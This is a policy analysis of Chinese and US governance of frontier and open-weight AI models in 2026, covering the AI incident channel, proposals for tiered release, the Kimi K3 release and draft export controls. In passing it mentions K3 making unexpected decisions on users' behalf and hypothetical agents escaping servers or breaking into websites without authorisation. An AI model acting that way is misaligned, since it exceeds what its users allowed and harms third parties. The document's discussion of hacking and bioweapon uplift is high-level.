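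In the West, the developer usually decides whether to release a model, within the law, and the government either intervenes after release or relies on voluntary testing beforehand. China regulates public chatbots more strictly but treats published weights much as the West does. Up to the summer of 2026, a laboratory in China or the West could publish a powerful model's weights online without asking permission.

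Western laboratories and governments have prioritised cyber and biological risks differently. The laboratories reached their biological thresholds before their cyber ones, and OpenAI still prioritises biological tests among its weapons tests because the harm could be worse. But the June executive order, the order against Anthropic and the alarm over Mythos were all about hacking. Even with far more published research to draw on, Washington also acted first on the danger it could observe, so the shortage of Chinese rules on AI-enabled biology is poor evidence of indifference.

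Westerners disagree about how urgent these risks are. In June leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically increasing cyber threats. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put America's lead over China at six to nine months, while others doubted that China had the chips to compete at the frontier. The security company Aisle claimed that its system already outperformed Mythos in several tests. If so, restricting access to one model would achieve little.

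On 14 September, Trump called warnings about AI a "global warming scam" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president, ETV Bharat reports. His cabinet was also divided over chips. In November, Bessent criticised the US Commerce Department for failing to blacklist a company suspected in a chip-smuggling investigation. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that month's new chip rule for the department to issue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

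### The September talks and the incident channel

When China and the United States met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Later that year, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

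Mythos's hacking ability alarmed the American and Chinese governments and revived their efforts to hold talks. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Bessent suggested that they might agree on good practice for testing models. Chinese and American teams then discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

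Trump and Xi agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official accounts are nearly identical in substance but name the dialogue differently. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet "by November". Trump disliked the word "artificial", and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use his term, but Xinhua's list of outcomes did not use it.

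Neither account of the agreement mentions hacking, pathogens or open models. In public, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

The US and Chinese governments left the hardest details of the incident channel open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country without authorisation. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the channel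 to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

By November the American description was more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the Shenzhen dialogue to include sharing testing methods and a direct way to alert the other side to serious incidents. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that people must stay in control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

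The channel works best for accidents with closed models. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can discover that the agent has escaped, stop it and tell its government, which can warn the other side. After an attack with downloaded weights, the two governments might not learn which model was used until investigators have examined the damage.

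## The Commerce Ministry's 2026 meetings and proposals for tiered release

On 7 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. The discussions included some models that the companies had not yet released. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and no official document from the meetings has appeared. Meanwhile, Chinese legal scholars had been publicly proposing more detailed rules on which models developers may publish.

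### What Reuters reported

The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission attended. Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies present. The list is slightly odd if the ministry was mainly worried about people downloading dangerous models. Alibaba and ByteDance kept their top models closed at the time, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which published theirs, are missing. Those two may still have attended, since Reuters did not claim to name every company.

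Some of the claims have more support than others. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a reprint of the story, gives the number of sources for each:

| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Authorities met companies about possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models | Three |
| The limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models | Two |
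| The scope was still undecided, and the limits might apply only to future models | Two |
| Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos | Two |
| Officials discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence | One |
| Officials raised new restrictions on who can fund Chinese AI start-ups | One |

The ministry, the planning commission and the three companies did not respond to Reuters' questions. Reuters' sources may also have had an interest in the outcome, for example if they worked for companies that wanted to discourage the idea. But according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times soon reported similar talks, writing on 21 July that regulators led by the Commerce Ministry were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. The ministry then proposed export rules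 for AI in October. The meetings therefore very likely took place, though the claims that depend on one person remain uncertain.

The proposed offence would apply to an engineer who sold a closed model's weights to a foreign rival, or to a hacker who stole them. It would not apply to a laboratory that published its own weights, because the laboratory would be giving away its own technology. The offence makes good sense as protection for trade secrets, but it would affect open releases only if the state had first forbidden them.

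Reuters could not find out how limits on overseas access would work, or whether they would come into force. Such limits are hard to interpret for open models, because weights on a public website are available in every country. Webster suggests in Transpacifica that the companies may have been discussing extra training to limit a model before publication, or keeping the most advanced versions closed. Applying the rules only to future models would also be realistic, since nobody can recall weights that are already public.

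### Worry about hacking, or about losing technology?

FDD, a Washington think tank, interprets the meetings as a sign of Beijing's growing concern over the cyber capabilities of its own AI sector. In its view, Chinese officials want the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open models but have begun to fear what the strongest ones can do. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that Beijing had watched Washington control access to dangerous tools such as Mythos and wanted to be able to do the same. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, also thought China would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous".

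The Reuters report supports only part of this reading. Two sources described serious worry about hacking, but the worry was that Washington might use Mythos, an American closed model, against China. Reuters does not report either source saying that officials feared what criminals might do with Qwen or GLM.

FDD also overstates how dangerous Chinese models were. It claims that Z.ai had publicly deployed products with capabilities similar to Mythos's, but in British tests that month, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as American models older than Mythos. Some of the measures FDD attributes to the ministry do not match the published Reuters text. FDD describes light licensing for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones, but Reuters took its example of graded controls from the legal scholars. FDD also mentions tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, whereas Reuters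 wrote of leaks and theft. The ministry later defended distillation as a widespread practice in both countries, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which would be hard to reconcile with plans to punish it.

Webster was more cautious about what the meetings meant. He accepted that consultations like these would be a sensible first step towards limiting open releases, but called the evidence "not at all conclusive". He named two developments that would suggest a real restriction:

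- Laboratories that used to publish their best models start to release them only in closed form.
- Published models show signs of limits that the government required.

The first of these signs could mislead, because a laboratory might close its best model for purely commercial reasons. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, and Webster thinks this was most likely because it wanted customers to use its large cloud business. The company resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, while seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host them. Limits required by the government would be stronger evidence, but outsiders could easily miss them, because a developer can remove abilities from a model without explaining why.

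Webster also gives reasons why officials might wait even if they take hacking seriously. A dangerous model can be used in an attack only by someone with the skill, computing power and motive, and China's most capable adversary, the United States, already has better models. Because Chinese laboratories trail the American leaders, any extraordinary danger will probably appear in the United States first, which may give Beijing time to stop a release. But a disaster traced to a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, so Beijing could have a selfish reason to prevent attacks on foreigners. Webster compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid.

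### Chen Bing's three tiers

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, held a roundtable on the regulation of open-source AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describe a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made there. Chen would divide open-source technology into three groups:

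- **Basic and general-purpose technology.** The developer files it with a regulator and can then release it.
- **Strategic and frontier technology.** It needs a security assessment and is subject to substantive export controls.
- **Core technology bearing on national security.** In principle, the developer does not release it openly, or does so only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

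Under this proposal, officials would decide before a model was released, while they could still prevent it. Another participant, Gu Lingyun of Peking University, also worried about losing track of published models, but described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for national sovereignty. A bank or ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using it even if a foreign supplier withdraws access.

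Chen's categories combine a model's danger with its value. A model might be "strategic" because it can break into computers or because foreign competitors would want it. An official could use the same review to protect hospitals from hackers or to shield Chinese companies from competition, and the public might never learn which reason decided the case.

Tiers also appeal to people who favour open models. Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law has argued for graded regulation, but in a June 2026 article he and Xu Lei present open weights as a way to offset American limits on computing power and help Chinese chips fit Chinese models. Someone with that view may accept a strict rule for a few models if the others are left alone.

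### Huang Li's negative list

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, proposes a narrower and stricter rule. The government would draw up a negative list, or list of prohibited activities, for models whose release would endanger national security. According to Cheung and Wang, Huang would bar developers from publishing weights that people could use to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in systems.

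Huang's proposal links the dangers to open weights far more directly than TC260's Framework, which discusses weapons, cyberattacks and removable safeguards in separate places. It is also good evidence that Chinese concern about AI-enabled biological weapons extends to the question of whether to publish a model. Major state social science funding supported the research, but that does not make the proposal government policy.

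The rule on vulnerabilities would need a threshold. Almost any model that is good at programming can find some flaws in software, and defenders need that skill to repair them. Read literally, the list would stop nearly every leading Chinese laboratory from publishing its best model. A workable version might cover only models that can find serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems without much human help. The biological rule would be difficult to apply because regulators would have to judge what a model could contribute to a weapon, but could not test this by letting anyone try to build one.

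### One model under both schemes

Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to publish a model that is as good at programming as the best American systems. In tests, it finds unknown flaws in widely used software and breaks into most of the simulated company networks. Even after the testers retrain it on biology, it gives novices no meaningful help with weapons.

Under Chen's scheme, the model is too advanced for simple filing, so it goes to a security assessment. The assessors might decide that its hacking ability makes it core technology that affects national security. The laboratory would then have to keep it closed, or perhaps share it with a small group of approved organisations, such as companies that protect the electricity grid. If the assessors classed it as frontier technology instead, the laboratory might still be able to publish it after meeting the export requirements.

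The answer is simpler under Huang's list. The laboratory may not publish the weights because the model can find serious vulnerabilities, and the reassuring biology result does not change that. The laboratory could still offer the model through an API, because the prohibition applies only to published weights.

If the laboratory removed the hacking ability and new tests confirmed that retraining did not bring it back, Huang's list would no longer prevent publication, however valuable the model was. Removing the ability would be hard, since a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. Even without that ability, the model would still be at the frontier under Chen's scheme and would still need a security assessment and export approval. Officials could refuse permission simply to keep a valuable technology in China. Adopting Huang's rule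 would therefore be much stronger evidence of a government's concern over misuse than adopting Chen's.

### From the roundtable to state media

The idea of grading AI by risk reached a wider audience in July. A Xinhua commentary on 19 July quoted the chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which called for exploring classified and graded management. But the statement was about AI in general, and such grading could apply as easily to medical software or self-driving cars as to published weights. Cheung and Wang report that by 27 July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers for open models to ordinary readers.

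Cheung and Wang conclude from these developments that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance. This is plausible, since state media sometimes prepare the public for a policy, and the Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on advanced models at the same time. But Cheung and Wang also acknowledge that legal scholars and official media were still only discussing the system, and that no legislation supported it. That more cautious description fits the July evidence better, because a commentary can test an idea or explain a debate without announcing a decision.

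These are academic proposals, although the scholars' links to official bodies can make them look more authoritative. The Supreme People's Court hosted the roundtable and its journal published a summary, but neither step amounted to adopting Chen's scheme. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who also favours graded rules, led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, an academic proposal that neither the legislature nor the central government commissioned.

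The court's national guidance on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, covers liability for harm rather than which models developers may release. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* describes 24 articles on matters such as copyright, cloned voices and self-driving cars. Under the guidance, judges should consider differences between open and closed models in how their risks spread and how far anyone can control them. Judges may also excuse some liability for people who share code free of charge and disclose its functions and security risks. This gives open-source developers a reason to disclose risks, but the guidance does not require a review before release.

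The court said it had left out questions that were still disputed, so the absence of tiers does not mean that it rejected them. Approving models is also not a court's job. Official support for openness continued into the autumn. In November, Xinhua reported from the World Internet Conference that China was still expanding its open models, and engineers from DeepSeek and Alibaba spoke there about balancing innovation with safety. Tiers would be compatible with that message if developers could still release most models freely.

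### What the meetings reveal about motive

The ministry published no text naming cyber or biological misuse as its reason. The closest evidence is the two sources' account of official worry about Mythos, which suggests concern about hacking but not about Chinese open models. Reuters reported nothing about biological weapons. Huang's proposal is not evidence of the ministry's reasons either, because nobody has shown that the officials at the meetings discussed it.

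There was also no rule yet that would have stopped a developer from publishing dangerous weights. The officials discussed limits on more open models, which would have had that effect, but the reported aim was to restrict overseas access. A rule that kept weights from foreigners but let Chinese users download them would still leave them available to criminals in China, who could easily send copies abroad.

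The timing of the meetings fits several explanations. Mythos had alarmed the Chinese government in the spring, and the United States restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June. But the meetings took place over the month before 7 July, so some may have come before the American order. Beijing had also been acting to keep AI companies and technology in China. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, and in early June it tightened its rules on overseas deals. According to Reuters' sources, the authorities were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws.

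A wish to protect technology explains more of the reported agenda than fear of misuse does. It accounts for the focus on foreigners, the proposed offence of leaking proprietary technology and the possible limits on investors. The headline of the Financial Times report, as listed by the Hoover Institution, also refers to stopping the West from "acquiring its advanced technologies and star start-ups". Concern over hacking may still have strengthened the case for restrictions, since officials who feared Mythos had good reason to keep any Chinese equivalent for themselves.

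## The release of Kimi K3 and Xi Jinping's support for open source

Events in July 2026 suggest that fear of misuse did not govern Chinese policy on open models. On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, its most capable model so far, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The next day Xi Jinping urged an international conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, even though the Commerce Ministry was consulting other companies that month about limits on advanced models.

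### Eleven days in July

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls it the first open model of that size. The company conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Within a day, however, K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched frontend coding ranking, according to The Wire China (2026). At first, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's website, apps and API.

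In its post, Moonshot acknowledges three limitations. K3 can become unstable if other software fails to pass back its earlier reasoning, and it is less pleasant to use than the best American models. It also sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, so Moonshot advises developers who need firm boundaries to spell them out. This is a mild form of the problem with agents that Chinese regulators had been warning about all year. The list does not mention hacking, weapons or anything people might do by retraining the weights.

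Chinese officials almost certainly knew that Moonshot planned to publish the weights. On 18 July the Beijing Municipal Government publicised the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and said that the full weights would follow soon. On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking tests of K3. Four days later Moonshot uploaded the weights, a technical report and some of its training tools, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, had written that he was surprised the Chinese government still allowed companies to release a model this capable with open weights.

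K3's licence protects Moonshot AI's revenue much more carefully than it guards against misuse. The licence, which the company posted with the weights, requires any business that sells access to models and has group revenue above US$20 million over any 12 months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Very large products must also display the name "Kimi K3". The separate agreement was a new requirement. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the licence for Kimi K2 a year earlier had added only the display rule. On misuse, K3's licence only requires users to obey applicable laws.

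### What Xi said

In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi made four recommendations to the world. In the first, on openness and innovation, he asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Near the end he returned to risk, asking for steady improvement in measures against loss of control.

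Xi did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he did not connect malicious use with published weights. In his passage on risk, he also complained about countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. American export controls are the obvious target. After this complaint in July, it would be a little awkward for Beijing to cite national security as a reason for keeping its own models from foreigners.

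Webster traces the wording of Xi's line about open source to a 2017 government plan for AI. In that plan, written before large language models existed, the wording referred to sharing technology in general. In 2026 it plainly covered open weights as well, but Xi was not ruling on any particular model. Webster sees the speech as evidence that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

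Specialists who commented in DigiChina's *Forum* found the passages on risk in Xi's speech more novel than the one on openness. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI, but doubted that this showed concern about misaligned models as Western researchers understand them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly or leave it to the end of their remarks, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. None of them took the speech as a promise that every future model could be open.

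Other official texts contain the same pairing. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through almost every industry by 2035. The plan stresses the value of a flourishing open-source ecosystem, according to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). A later plan for factories, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls in one sentence for both a world-leading open-source ecosystem and stronger governance of safety and security. Open source was therefore established policy well before K3, and Xi was repeating it to a foreign audience.

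### Too few chips

Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than their American rivals. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to a record on GitHub cited by Cheung and Wang. They also cite a US congressional commission's estimate that the four largest American technology companies spent at least US$350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than US$40 billion.

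Publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own chips, though it does not give Moonshot more chips for training. Within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not keep up with demand. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes open release as a way to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. By the day the weights came out, seven providers were selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. The shortage shows why open release made commercial sense, but it did not cause the decision, because Moonshot had promised the weights before it ran short.

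The argument that open weights help Chinese chipmakers is more speculative. Most AI software works best with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard to switch to another manufacturer's hardware. If a leading model's weights are public, a Chinese chipmaker can adjust its software until that model runs well on its chips. Liang believed that Chinese products were rapidly eroding Nvidia's advantage, although he said it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. K3 is weak evidence of this benefit. *Kimi K3* (2026), a set-up guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, marks four types of hardware as verified, all of them American. Moonshot could also have given Huawei the weights without publishing them.

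### Friends abroad

Chinese open models are popular in poorer countries mostly because they are cheap. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) describes them as often more affordable than American models, especially for the developing world. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. They also report that developers have built more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and that Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen.

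Beijing has used this popularity in its diplomacy. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in the city. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system. He did not promise them models, but Ke Jixin, a vice-minister in the industry ministry, said that China would provide open-source, high-performance models to the world, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

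Some Chinese scholars expect China to gain influence by sharing its models. Zhang Huibin, who also favours graded regulation, argues that countries which adopt China's open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. Schaefer similarly sees a rare chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology. But dependence is harder to create with open weights than with a hosted service, because a foreign government that has downloaded Qwen can keep using and retraining it whatever Beijing does. Schaefer also said she would remain unconvinced by the new organisation until a broader range of countries joined.

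### Models that nobody can switch off

The same independence appeals to the Chinese state. Zhang and his co-author Xu Lei identify three dangers in relying on a foreign closed model: data leaves the country, nobody in China can inspect the system, and its owner can cut off service. A Chinese closed model removes the first two dangers, but its owner could still cut off service. Cheung and Wang conclude that the government, banks and the military can run models offline and retrain them on classified data only if they have the weights.

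Large models can now run outside huge data centres, so an office could run one on a server disconnected from the internet. A copy of the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on Dell's website lists one of Dell's servers as compatible.

Chinese officials want to hold the weights so that they can use the model securely offline, but this does not explain why they would want everyone else to have them. The army could obtain K3 from Moonshot under a confidential contract. Publication saves thousands of smaller public bodies from negotiating their own contracts, but it also gives foreign armies the same model. Military use is therefore a weaker argument for letting a company post weights on Hugging Face than the shortage of chips or the wish for foreign users.

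### What the companies gain

Moonshot and Z.AI have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights, even without encouragement from Beijing. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the managers' minds by showing that a company could become famous by opening its model and still earn money from its API. He also said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". American customers can run open weights on their own servers without sending data to China.

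Releasing open models can also cost developers revenue, because customers who run a free copy may not pay, while training becomes more expensive with each generation. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who wanted more revenue from the API. Moonshot tried to compromise with its licence for K3, which gives most users the model free but requires large companies that resell it to make a deal with Moonshot.

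### Is K3 too big to be dangerous?

One argument for releasing K3 is that few people can run it at scale. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang on 17 July that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changed little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has that power, already has better models. This argument does not address harm to other countries, such as a gang using K3 to extort money from a hospital in Brazil.

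K3's hardware requirements may limit who can run it. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). Webster says that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to operate at full capacity.

However, Moonshot's recommendation is about efficiency, which matters most to a company serving many customers. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, according to Lambda, an American cloud company. The hardware must hold the whole model in memory but computes with only a small part of it at each step. Lambda runs K3 on 16 accelerators, and vLLM's guide describes a two-server set-up. The rental marketplace Vast.ai offers K3 on demand on one machine with eight of Nvidia's newer chips, according to its *Kimi K3* page. An attacker can rent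 such a machine for a few hours instead of buying it.

Many attackers would not need that. UK AISI and CAISI allowed K3 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that it broke into once in ten attempts. Moonshot charges US$0.30 per million tokens for input that its servers have recently processed, US$3 for new input and US$15 for output, so an attempt that used the full allowance would cost between US$30 and US$1,500. The actual cost is probably near the bottom of that range, because Moonshot says more than 90% of input in coding work is charged at the lowest rate. A provider can notice an attack and close the account, but Moonshot's licence does not require providers to monitor for attacks, and the attacker can try another provider.

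Smaller versions of K3 need even less hardware. Vast.ai lists copies compressed to one or two bits per parameter instead of four. At two bits, the model would take up about 700 gigabytes, which is far too much for a laptop but would fit on a single large server. Compression usually reduces a model's ability somewhat, and the British and American institutes did not test compressed copies, so it is unclear how well these can hack. Developers can also distil K3 into a much smaller model, which might well run on an ordinary computer.

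Cost is a bigger obstacle to retraining K3 than to running it. Tse and colleagues agree that, for this reason, misuse of frontier open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They divide potential users into ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a laboratory's. But the weaker groups can download models that a stronger group has altered. An attacker may not need to retrain K3 to use it for hacking, because its safeguards did not stop the British and American testers.

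The argument from cost is weakest for biological weapons. Someone planning an attack might need a few hundred good answers over several weeks, which any of these set-ups could supply. The real obstacles would still be equipment and laboratory skill. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer of a rival model, provided some early evidence on K3. Ten people using K3 and ten using Beam tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. The K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group scored 0.4.

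The developer says the study that found this gap is not statistically significant, and the developer had an interest in making Beam look safe by comparison. The participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. No one attempted the task without a model, although *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes that comparison as the basis of an uplift trial. The result therefore suggests that K3 will help more than Beam will, but does not show how much K3 adds to an internet search. Chinese officials could not have known about the result in July.

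The argument also weakens as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking operations. The best closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 did so by the summer. Moonshot says K3's design turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. If that continues, a later model will do what K3 does with much less hardware. The expense of running K3 caused some delay and probably kept casual criminals from running private copies, but it is a poor reason to treat publication as harmless.

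### Why nobody stopped it

Beijing had eleven days' notice of the release and the power to stop it, so Webster infers that officials did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. They may have thought that the danger was small, or that the benefits outweighed it.

There is a fairly good case for the first explanation, that Beijing allowed K3's release because the model was not yet dangerous enough to stop. K3 was much worse at hacking than the models the United States already had. Webster adds that China was very vulnerable to foreign sabotage and espionage before language models existed, so another hacking tool changes the problem but does not necessarily make it much worse. He also doubts that officials feared domestic dissidents with powerful models, because anyone trying to reach many Chinese people online must get past identity checks and surveillance.

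The second explanation fits better with what officials said and did. The Commerce Ministry would have had little reason to discuss limits on advanced models if everyone thought the models were harmless, although such limits can also serve to protect technology. Xi emphasized risk in the same speech in which he praised open source. The benefits of open source were also large and immediate, while the likely victims of an attack using K3 were uncertain and often foreign.

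The two explanations can be true of different models. Officials may have thought K3's extra danger small and the danger from its successors real, which would have made waiting sensible. Or nobody may have made a considered judgement. No Chinese body is clearly in charge of judging frontier models, so a release can go ahead because no ministry takes responsibility for stopping it. Officials may also have asked Moonshot for private tests or changes before publication, which outsiders might not see.

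The answers to the four questions mostly suggest that concern over cyber and biological risks had little effect on China's policy towards open models in July 2026. Xi's speech mentions malicious use and loss of control, but not hacking or biology. No rule stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights. Mythos had provided evidence of risk in the spring, and British and American tests of K3 then provided more, but Moonshot went ahead with the release four days after those tests. Other factors, above all the shortage of chips and the pursuit of users abroad, explain the support for openness well.

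The events of July 2026 therefore rule out the strong claim that security fears already determined whether Chinese models were released openly. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous a model would have to be before Beijing blocked its open release. The shortage of chips and the search for foreign users would be equally good reasons to release a far more dangerous model. If Beijing held such a model back while both reasons still applied, fear of misuse would be a much more credible explanation.

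## The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, less than three months after Moonshot published Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls that would cover new models of K3's size. Under the proposal, Announcement No. 48, a Chinese developer would need the state's permission to publish the weights of such a model. The Commerce Ministry says it would grant this permission almost automatically.

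The announcement would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue:

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Biomedicine | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Solar power | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| All | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), cites the ministries' legal authority but does not explain why they chose these technologies. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson gave the reasons in a set of questions and answers, which the technology news site ITHome (2026) reprinted in full.

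### What is already in force

According to CSET, which translated the July 2025 edition of the catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies at all but can export restricted ones with a licence. The 2025 revision added battery manufacturing technologies, so Beijing was already using the catalogue to control exports in industries where China is strong.

Announcement No. 48 does not change the catalogue yet. The ministries invited comments until 15 November on the choice of technologies, the technical thresholds and the planned exceptions. But one duty took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, including exports that it had already begun but not completed. Companies must register in three situations:

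- They transfer ownership of the technology abroad.
- They license technology in China for use abroad.
- The owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.

The ministry can add other situations by notice. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that registration is a separate system from licensing, meant to show officials what companies are exporting and to guard against risks. Registration is not a request for approval. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

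It is unclear whether a laboratory must register before it publishes a model's weights. An open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, which seems to fit the second situation. But the ministry asks exporters to identify the recipient, destination and expected price, and a free public download has no single recipient and no price. The law firm Akin says in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the range of activities companies must register is unsettled.

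The consultation ended on schedule, according to Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal, although the firm seems to have written it before the consultation closed.

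The Commerce Ministry took about a year to complete the last major revision of the catalogue, publishing a draft in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. Han Kun reports that the ministry narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technologies after companies commented. If the ministries take as long this time, the registration duty will last until late 2027, and the thresholds may change before anyone has to obtain a licence.

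### The hacking items

The ministries would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, adapt it to get past defences, and produce variants that security software does not recognise. According to Akin, the ban would apply only to technology that meets certain performance thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ban would also cover AI-assisted network attacks.

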